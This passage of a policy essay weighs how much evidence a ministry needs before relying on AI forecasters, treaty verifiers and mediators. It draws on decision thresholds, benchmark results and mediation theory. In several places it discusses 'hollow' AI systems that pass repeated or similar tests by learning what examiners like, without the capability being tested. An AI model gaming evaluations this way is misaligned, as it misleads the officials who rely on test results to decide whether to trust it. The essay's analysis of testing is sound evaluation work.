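Either claim can turn out to be false. A verifier that finds only 40 of 100 breaches that testers planted has failed, even if its reports are well written. A real system may fall somewhere between sound and hollow, but two cases are enough to show how the decision works.

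A narrow use of an AI system also requires less trust than a broad one. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a person who is unsure what an AI system believes and wants. She should hand over every possible decision only if she would defer to all of the system's expectations and its goals match hers almost perfectly. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less trust and goal agreement. The model assumes that both parties calculate expected value perfectly, which real AI systems may not do.

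In one of their examples, a woman has no idea whether it will rain, and someone is about to offer her a bet on it at a price she does not yet know. Her adviser always leans the right way but is badly underconfident, so it puts rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the adviser choose as by choosing herself. Yet she should not take its 60% at face value, because at a high price the adviser will refuse a bet she would be sure to win. A ministry could likewise trust a forecaster to choose between two ceilings without trusting every probability it gives.

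Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a capable agent changes which decisions people face. For example, two states with an AI verifier might sign a deeper agreement than they would entrust to human inspectors. The loss in the reliance claim should then cover that whole agreement, since all of it would be at risk if the verifier only appeared capable.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the system is sound, *B* the gain from using it if it is, and *L* the loss if it is hollow. Both *B* and *L* compare the system with the procedure it would replace. Relying on the system is then worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is positive only when

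*q* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

For the forecaster, *B* is 10 and *L* is 20, so the ministry should rely on it only if it is more than 67% likely to be sound. For the verifier, *B* is 4 and *L* is 76, so the threshold is 95%.

Two medical researchers, Pauker and Kassirer, derived the same rule for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. The net benefit of treating a sick patient replaces *B*, and the net harm of treating a healthy one replaces *L*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly without treatment, but want near certainty before giving toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

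The rule can go wrong if the probability and the stakes are mixed. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) discuss patients at risk of a second blood clot. If doctors define the disease as having another clot, they count the clot twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the harm that treatment would prevent. A ministry would make a similar mistake if it called a verifier sound whenever the treaty survived. Soundness should refer to what the system does, such as how many breaches it finds, and whether the treaty survives should be counted in *B* and *L*.

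The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the probability required to authorise an AI agent's action should never fall as the action becomes more severe. The threshold here also never falls as *L* rises, provided *B* stays fixed. But agreements between great powers usually raise the gain and the loss together, and doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Higher stakes do justify spending more on tests, because a wrong choice has worse consequences.

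A ministry can reduce the amount of evidence it needs by keeping an independent check. The FDA rates risk by a model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong answer. In one hypothetical example, a model alone decides which drug trial participants can go home without 24 hours of monitoring for a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume. A wrong answer would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium.

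The verifier's threshold responds in the same way. Suppose inspectors still visit a random half of the sites and catch 92 in 100 of the breaches there, regardless of which ones the AI system has missed. Together, the inspectors and a hollow verifier would catch about 55 in 100 breaches, compared with 16 for the verifier alone. The threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.86, and the visits keep the inspectors in practice in case the ministry needs them.

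### Why weak tests hardly help

Suppose the ministry starts with *q* at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Each test the system passes multiplies the odds by the rate at which sound systems pass, divided by the rate at which hollow ones do. To reach 0.95, the verifier needs odds of 19 to 1.

If systems with real coordination ability pass a test 90% of the time and systems without it pass 50% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds that a system has the ability by only 1.8. A panel's opinion of a well-written report might be a test this weak, since polish alone will often win the panel over. If systems without the ability pass just 10% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by 9.

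| Independent passes in a row | Probability of soundness if hollow systems pass 50% of the time | Probability of soundness if hollow systems pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 5 | just under 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |

The forecaster clears its threshold of 0.67 after two passes of the weak test. The verifier needs six passes of the weak test but only two of the strong one. Reducing how often sound systems fail the weak test would barely help. Even if they never failed it, each pass would only double the odds that a system is sound, because half of the hollow systems would still pass.

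Relying on weak tests also means rejecting more good systems. A ministry that demands six straight passes on weak tests will reject about 47% of sound systems, compared with 19% if it demands two straight passes of the strong test. The number of passes needed also depends on the starting figure. If the ministry begins at 0.1, perhaps because earlier products of this kind have mostly disappointed, it needs nine weak passes or three strong ones.

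### When a clean record stops counting

These figures assume that the passes are independent, so that a hollow system's success on one test does not change its chances on the next. This is usually false when the tests are similar. Suppose half of all hollow systems have learned the style the examiners like and pass every time, while the other half fail every time. Hollow systems as a group still pass a single test 50% of the time, and the first pass still raises *q* from 0.50 to 0.64.

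After the first test, each further pass slightly lowers the probability that the system is sound, because the only hollow systems left are those that never fail, while a sound system still fails one test in ten. That probability is 0.62 after two passes, 0.54 after five and 0.41 after ten.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found a similar effect in safety-critical software, such as protection systems for nuclear power plants and self-driving cars, where failures can cluster. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. Salako and Zhao's method is for assessors who cannot justify a full set of starting beliefs. The assessor states only a few, such as her confidence that the failure rate meets the developers' target, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent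 with them.

If the assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, operational testing is futile, because a run of successes will eventually reduce her confidence. A flawless run can even support less confidence than a run with a few failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) helps explain why. An assessor who cannot rule out dependence between tests must allow for the possibility that the system is unreliable but the tests depend on each other in a way that makes a flawless run likely.

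Both papers also find conditions under which assuming independence does little harm to a cautious estimate. The software they study either works or fails on each run, which is much easier to judge than strategic advice. Even so, a ministry with weak grounds for trusting a system should not expect to strengthen them by repeating one exam. It would learn more from different material, different examiners or an opponent who tries to fool the system, since each gives a system that only sounds capable a new way to fail.

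### Human institutions also judge badly

Critics of caution can correctly object that people hold AI advisers to a standard that human institutions have never met. This objection can greatly lower the threshold, because *B* and *L* are both measured against the procedure already in use. In the police case, for instance, the confirmation bias came from the officers.

The verifier's threshold depends heavily on how good the inspectors are. If they catch 92 breaches in 100, the threshold is 0.95. If they catch 76, the gain from a sound verifier rises to 20 and the loss from a hollow one falls to 60, so the threshold drops to 0.75. If they catch only 60, it is 0.55, and a single pass of the weak test would be enough. A ministry therefore needs to test its inspectors as well as the AI system. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly requires independent validation of the reference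 process that shares authority with AI recommendations in its scheme.

Sometimes there is no working procedure to replace. Suppose that without AI verification the two states in the earlier payoff table would both race and get 1 each. With a sound verifier, both could hold back and get 4 each. With an unsound one, this state would get 0 because it would hold back while its rival raced undetected. The gain is then 3, the loss is 1, and the threshold is only 0.25.

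That is the strongest argument for relying early on an imperfect verifier, but it depends on how bad it is to be fooled. Katzke and Futerman's assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage suggests that valuing that outcome at 0 is much too mild. If it were worth −56, the loss would be 57 and the threshold would return to 0.95. Two officials who agree on every test result could still disagree about using the system because they assign different values to being fooled.

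### What waiting costs

Testing takes time, and Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that small differences in time could matter a great deal. When AI is advancing quickly, it can reach a new level of capability within a few months, so developing a protective tool, such as an AI verifier, slightly faster might make it available before the danger it is meant to counter. One organisation can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous tool may require wide agreement.

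Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares possible sequences of events. In one, AI changes the world only modestly until a sudden breakthrough, and people face extremely advanced systems while still relying on roughly today's institutions. In another, AI tools that help people understand and make decisions spread first, so people face later dangers with a better understanding of their situation and better ways to coordinate. Forethought concedes that such tools could also mislead people on a large scale.

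Whether this lowers the threshold depends on what gets worse during the wait. If laboratories become better at hiding training runs, human inspectors will catch fewer of them, and the verifier's threshold will fall as it did in the examples above. But the same tricks may also fool the AI verifier, so the ministry needs evidence that the verifier's detection rate is falling less than the inspectors', not only that the inspectors are missing more runs.

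Benefits lost during testing have a different effect. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) showed that a doctor who can order a test faces two thresholds for the probability of disease. She should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test only in between. The same approach works for the verifier. Suppose the ministry can run the two strong tests, which a sound system passes together 81% of the time and a hollow one 1% of the time. The ministry will use the verifier only if it passes both, and will lose some of the benefit while waiting for the results.

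| Share of the gain lost during testing | Reject without testing if *q* is below | Rely without testing if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Half | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.70 | 0.95 |

As delay does more harm, testing makes sense for fewer systems, and the ministry can rely on the verifier without testing it at a somewhat lower probability that it is sound. That threshold never drops below 0.95, however urgent the decision is, because below 0.95 keeping the inspectors is better than relying on the verifier. The benefits lost to delay are therefore a reason to start testing sooner and to use faster tests. Forethought's proposals fit this reading, since they include collecting specialised data and building benchmarks for negotiation tools before the tools are ready. Developers will then train towards the benchmarks, so the ministry should keep some of its tests private.

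### Early trust will go to some tool

Forethought argues that careful builders should not leave the field to careless ones. That argument is about who should build these tools, and it does not change *B* or *L* for a ministry deciding whether to use one. A careful builder's system can still be hollow, and the builder's good intentions affect *q* only to the extent that they make the system more likely to be sound.

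A ministry may need less evidence for a new system when officials would otherwise use something worse. If staff already paste confidential papers into a general chatbot and act on its replies, the ministry should compare the new system with that practice. It should also consider whether it could stop the practice instead.

Early reliance may also raise the threshold. If trust lock-in would make a hollow forecaster hard to remove, *L* has to include the losses from bad decisions in later years. Tripling the forecaster's loss from 20 to 60 raises its threshold from 0.67 to 0.86. Forethought doubts that developing tools earlier makes harmful lock-in more likely, since some tool will come first in any case. But a tool can be first to market without any ministry relying on it to settle decisions.

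A ministry that accepts Forethought's point can help careful builders by testing their systems early. It can record a system's answers on live cases without acting on them, so a good tool can earn trust through its results. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on how to test a verifier before either knows what it will report. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which would cost less than building their own.

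## Checking an AI forecaster's record

A ministry has far more evidence about AI forecasters than about mediators or verifiers. AI systems have made hundreds of thousands of forecasts whose outcomes are now known, many on the same kinds of question that skilled people answered. These forecasts form a track record, a scored history of judgments recorded before anyone knew the answers. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters. How much a ministry can rely on this result depends on how the tests worked and how closely their questions resemble its own.

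### Keeping the answers out of the test

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened. In December, for example, a tester could ask whether a ceasefire signed in March would last until June. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak into such a test. In parametric leakage, the developer trained the model on text that contains the outcome. In feature leakage, the system receives information from after the forecast's supposed date, as when its search tool returns an article from July. Testers often don't know exactly when a model's training data ends, and a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as developers train newer models on more of the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the best-known live benchmark, gives these as reasons to ask only about the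 future.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, runs that benchmark and publishes 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other 250 are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, according to the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* One in September 2025 was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of that month. Entrants submit probabilities, and the Institute scores them as events unfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, points out that a model cannot have learned an outcome in training if it hasn't happened yet.

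The drawback of checking a forecaster's record is having to wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench's questions run from a week to ten years, but most of those with known answers are the short ones.

### Scoring a probability

The Institute's scores are based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

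This rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects luck, which no forecaster can remove. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misjudging the probability. It is zero only when the forecast *p* equals the true probability *q*, so flattery and fluent reasoning do not improve the score.

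The formula also links differences in score to the size of a forecaster's errors. A forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on every question scores 0.01 worse than one who knows the true chances, and one who is off by 20 points scores 0.04 worse.

Raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions depend more on luck than others. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average 0.25 on events with even odds but about 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. Two forecasters should therefore answer the same questions, or someone has to adjust their scores for difficulty. The Institute adjusts the scores and converts them to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for an adjusted score *B*. A perfect score of 0 becomes 100, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets about 50.

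### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, runs several stages of search, combines forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

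The Institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A value of 0.41 is almost no evidence that the superforecasters are better than Cassi. It does not show that they are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions will often miss a real difference.

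The Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so its comparison of people and machines relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

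### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids comparing bots with old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, according to its analysis, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 scored questions that it set for 173 bots. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. They chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, combined each group's forecasts into a team answer, and compared the teams.

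Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a head-to-head score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Were the Pros ahead by more than chance would explain? |
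|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. There are too few questions to measure a remaining gap this small. The 95% interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest lead.

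Individual Pros have kept a clearer advantage. Nine of the ten outranked every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Bots do better as a team, since the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in the spring. But adding weak bots lowers the team's score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer. A ministry should therefore ask which system or combination of systems produced the score it has seen.

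The most publicised result is weaker evidence. According to the Hindustan Times, on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang estimated that he built the winning bot in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that a Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches, though its writer no longer thinks that AI cannot compete with the best people.

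### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the parity claim comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses. It stands to lose business if customers believe the claim, but readers can check its objections against the evidence.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people on average forecast each question, while even the company's most basic projects use at least sixteen. A commenter on the Institute's forum post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single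 model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

The Metaculus results partly address the first objection, because current professionals answered the same questions as current bots. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's earlier finding that the Pros won "by a large margin". That finding fits three of the four seasons to mid-2025 but neither season of 2026. Nobody has tested whether a team of superforecasters who argue with one another would restore a clear human lead.

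Good Judgment also objects to the benchmark's questions. One market question the Institute gave as an example asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely settle from climate data. Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations where data are scarce. The benchmark contains only yes-or-no questions, and it does not test whether a system can work out what to ask. In the company's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or left the conditions for a "yes" unclear. A ministry has to write its own questions, so this weakness could matter even if every forecast were excellent.

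Good Judgment's last objection is that an AI system may be repeating what markets already predict. When the Institute showed market prices to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and mentioned in its explanations that it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with the September 2025 rate cut, when its superforecasters held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Yet a forecaster at 100% scores only 0.0064 better than one at 92% if the event happens, so one such success is little evidence of skill.

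### What copying the market price would score

In *The Copier Line*, an unreviewed forum post from August, Dominus (2026) tried to measure how much copying market prices matters. For each market question, the Institute's data includes a market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged.

The Institute measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts are due. It subtracts this from each forecaster's Brier score and adds the average difficulty of all the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August. Copying the due-date price therefore gives an adjusted score of 0.0769, or 100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3 on the Brier Index. The price in the prompt is older and scores about 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives 70.9.

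| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Institute's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. More than nine-tenths of that advantage came from the market prices they were shown, and they would have scored higher by repeating those prices. The superforecasters saw the prices too. The baseline models are not the best AI forecasters and lack the search tools and elaborate procedures of systems such as Cassi's, but nobody has published the same comparison for the outside entrants.

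Dominus also tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see whether its results could be luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 scored worse than the market and none scored better. The method, as the post describes it, compares entries with the due-date price, which was more accurate than the price in the prompt, although Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they had been shown. The comparison with the price in the prompt is less one-sided. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than copying that price, though Dominus did not test whether those differences could be luck.

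Without the correction, the superforecasters and Cassi both beat the market, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus considers the uncorrected p-values fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for leading the same leaderboard. By Dominus's count, about two entries would have appeared to beat the market by chance even if none had a real advantage.

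A reader can recompute the copying scores with the formula above, and can also recompute the superforecasters' score. Their raw Brier score of 0.0830 is 0.0173 better than the market's 0.1003 on their 57 resolved questions. Subtracting 0.0173 from 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to the published 75.6. Recounting the 442 takes more work, but the Institute publishes the forecasts and scoring code, and Dominus links the code for the analysis. A reader can't tell from public data why an entry resembles the market, because outside entrants don't publish their prompts and an independent forecaster who agrees with the market would produce the same pattern as a copier.

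Because of the same arithmetic, comparing scores from different dates is misleading. In April the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The questions had become harder for the market to predict, which lowered every index score. The gap between an AI system's August score and the superforecasters' April score is therefore partly an artefact of the scale.

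Copying market prices is a serious problem for a ministry, because those prices are free and the questions it would pay to have answered usually have no market. The ministry should therefore ask a supplier to run the system on the same questions with and without access to market prices, including any it could find online. The Metaculus results are somewhat reassuring, because the bots came close to the Pros without being able to see the Pros' forecasts, though they could still look up related prices elsewhere.

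Trading profits suggest that some AI systems can identify when a market price is wrong. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, made 6% from June to September on a $100,000 portfolio, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A trader can bet only when a system's forecast is far from the market price, whereas a benchmark scores the system on every question. But people who lose money on such bets rarely announce it, and the public does not know how many have tried.

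### How many questions a comparison takes

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether an AI forecaster is better than its analysts. Both answer the same questions, and the ministry takes the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If those differences have a standard deviation of σ, and the ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

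*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 7.84 × σ²/δ²

resolved questions. With δ at 0.01 and σ at 0.15, that is about 1,760.

The σ of 0.15 is an assumption. On events with even odds, the standard deviation of the difference in scores equals the gap between the two forecasts, so 0.15 is about right if the system and the analysts typically differ by 15 percentage points on uncertain questions. σ will be smaller if the forecasters mostly agree or if many of the questions are nearly settled. The interval Dominus reports for the superforecasters against the market implies a σ of about 0.065.

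| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if σ = 0.15 | Questions needed if σ = 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,760 | about 330 |
| 0.02 | about 440 | about 83 |
| 0.04 | about 110 | about 21 |

Nobody publishes a count of treaty-relevant questions that resolve each year. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* says that Metaculus will choose roughly 35 questions on all subjects for a contest covering all of 2027. If a ministry had 40 resolved questions a year on AI agreements alone, it would need 44 years to detect a difference of 0.01 with the larger σ and about eight with the smaller one, and its supplier would have replaced the system many times by then.

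A year's forty questions are still useful. With σ at 0.15, they would give an 80% chance of detecting a score difference of about 0.066, which is the gap between a forecaster who knows the true chances and one who is off by 26 percentage points. A ministry could therefore reject a very bad forecaster within a year but could not rank two good ones. It would learn faster from many small questions close to the subject, such as whether a state will admit an inspection team by March or report its computing capacity on time. But forecasts about the same negotiation tend to be right or wrong together, so forty questions about it may provide much less information than forty unrelated ones.

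By the same calculation, the spring interval in the Metaculus results implies that reliably detecting a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or about seventeen seasons with 99 shared questions each. A ministry doesn't need to wait that long if both the Pros and the bots would be good enough.

Sellers on both sides can publish records that are too short. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. One race was still undecided at the time. Counting it for the other candidate would worsen the superforecasters' score by 0.022, more than their lead of 0.015. They would still be ahead of Polymarket, whose score would worsen more, but sixteen races on a single night are far too few to show who forecasts better in general.

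### The questions policy turns on

In the slowdown example, the ministry asks whether an outside laboratory will train a larger model under each ceiling. That question is conditional on a policy, is about cause and effect, concerns AI progress, and covers a longer period than a tournament season, and the forecaster's record is weak in all four respects.

A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Companies already sell such forecasts as a feature. In November 2026, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts were working on a benchmark that would give a better measure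 within months.

Conditional forecasts also take longer to score. If the ministry adopts the strict ceiling, it will never learn what would have happened under the loose one. If conditions come true half the time, a comparison that needs 1,760 resolved questions has to start with about 3,520. Even a long record would mostly cover policies that governments chose, which may differ from the ones they rejected.

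Causal questions add another difficulty, because a correct conditional forecast can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that relations between the rival states are equally likely to be good or bad. Governments choose a strict ceiling 80% of the time when relations are good and 20% of the time when they are bad, and the ceiling has no effect on the outside laboratory.

| | Chance of a larger model under a strict ceiling | Chance under a loose ceiling |
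|---|---|---|
| Relations are good | 10% | 10% |
| Relations are bad | 40% | 40% |
| Relations unknown | 16% | 34% |

A perfect forecaster who did not know the state of relations would correctly answer 16% and 34%. The ministry would conclude that a strict ceiling roughly halves the risk, when the ceiling has no effect. It could avoid this mistake by asking for separate forecasts under good and bad relations, but it would have to think of doing so.

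An AI system can do this for far more cases than people can. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human panel but would only take an AI system more computing time. At least one company tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, though no study shows how well it works. The Institute is looking for evidence in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect. The Institute hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and the real world, but this hasn't been shown yet.

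According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems, that year. Progress in AI forecasting may be another case. In a February 2026 survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human standard by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2033. The Institute announced likely parity five months later, but parity falls short of beating the standard, and some respondents had warned that the benchmark's design would make an early win easier.

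Experts disagree about what these misses mean. Since different AI capabilities advance together, the misses may amount to one large error, which would be weak evidence about the next few years. Or the usual method may suit this field badly. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, which goes wrong when the trend is steep. The experts at the Institute doubted that telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress would help, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what follows from that assumption. A ministry setting a training ceiling should therefore be especially wary when an AI forecaster gives a low probability that an outside laboratory will catch up.

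Long-range forecasts are almost untested. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill can therefore extend the useful range of forecasts, but the study tested people, over less than a year. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks that humans still have an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but acknowledges that good AI forecasters are too recent for a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of forecasts over twenty-five years, which also tested humans. Ideally, researchers would train a model with no knowledge of modern events and ask it to forecast them, but they would have to keep every trace of the answers out of its training data.

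An AI forecaster can answer almost any question, even when it lacks evidence. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus director asked the company's Autocast tool how likely a war between the United States and China was, and whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A probability for 2100 looks the same as one for next month, so an official would have to know the tool's record on each kind of question to see how their reliability differs.

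### Governments as customers

Governments have begun to buy these services. Mantic has worked for the British government, according to the Hürriyet Daily News, and gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation in its sector may develop. The newspaper does not say what Mantic did for the government or whether officials relied on it. One of Preseen's founders says hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can act fast when they see a chance of profit. They also find out that a forecast was wrong sooner than a ministry planning a treaty would.

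The case for using AI forecasters now rests mainly on their being cheaper and faster than people. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Ministries take many small decisions without any forecast, and for these an AI system only has to beat an official's guess. The Metaculus results are good evidence that the best systems can do that on short-range questions with clear outcomes. This evidence supports using them to inform a decision about next month's negotiating session, but it offers little support for letting them choose the ceiling, which requires conditional and causal skills that the record does not cover.

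*Telling the Future* argues that a single probability is hard to act on because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. AI systems can answer these questions at length. But tournaments score only the probability, so a system with an excellent record can still give a persuasive, mistaken explanation of what drives the risk. A ministry can test explanations by turning them into forecasts. If the system's explanation is that a laboratory will hold back because it is short of chips, the ministry can ask for the probability that it will hold back if a large shipment arrives, and record the answer beforehand.

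## Checking whether an AI mediator produces agreements that hold

When two states sign an AI mediator's draft, their signatures don't show that the terms were the best available or that either side will keep them. Signing therefore doesn't provide a score comparable to the one an AI forecaster gets when its predictions are checked against events. A ministry has to decide what a mediator must achieve and measure each requirement separately.

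### What a mediator between states must achieve

A mediator has to find terms that each side prefers to no deal. Negotiators call the worst terms a party would accept its reservation point. Suppose the two states in the slowdown talks are negotiating a training ceiling on a scale from 0 to 100. State A fears its rival's progress and would sign any ceiling up to 60. State B wants to train larger models and would sign any ceiling of 40 or more. Both prefer any ceiling between 40 and 60 to no treaty.

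Each state can gain by lying about its limit. If a mediator proposes the midpoint of the stated limits, honest parties get a ceiling of 50. If State B claims it cannot go below 50, the proposal rises to 55 and State B gains five points. If State A then claims it cannot go above 45, the stated limits no longer overlap and the talks fail, although any ceiling from 40 to 60 would have suited both.

Impossibility theorems rule out a complete solution, as Forethought concedes, and in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite calculated how much is lost. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale and every point is worth the same. Unless an outsider subsidises the deal or forces a party to sign, even the best procedure achieves on average only 27/32, or about 84%, of the gains that honest parties would share. Under that procedure the sides reach a deal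 only when their real limits overlap by at least 25 points, so States A and B would not reach one. A ministry should not expect a mediator to score 100% when the parties pursue their own interests.

The mediator must also protect what each side tells it in confidence, but its proposals can reveal this information. If State A reported a limit of 60 and knows the mediator splits the difference, it can work out from a proposal of 50 that State B reported 40. A mediator could blur its proposals to prevent this, but some would then fall outside the range both sides accept.

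Finally, the parties have to keep the terms. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by breaking the agreement, even if both prefer it to no deal. Vague drafting can get such an agreement signed. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI mediators built from 972 real disputes, includes "strategic ambiguity" among eleven mediation strategies, most of them from Chinese manuals for practitioners. In its example, the mediator says that quarrels are normal for a young couple and that there is no need to dwell on who is right. That may be good advice in a marriage, but a treaty that never defines a "training run" is likely to cause a dispute over the first large one.

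### Statements a group can endorse

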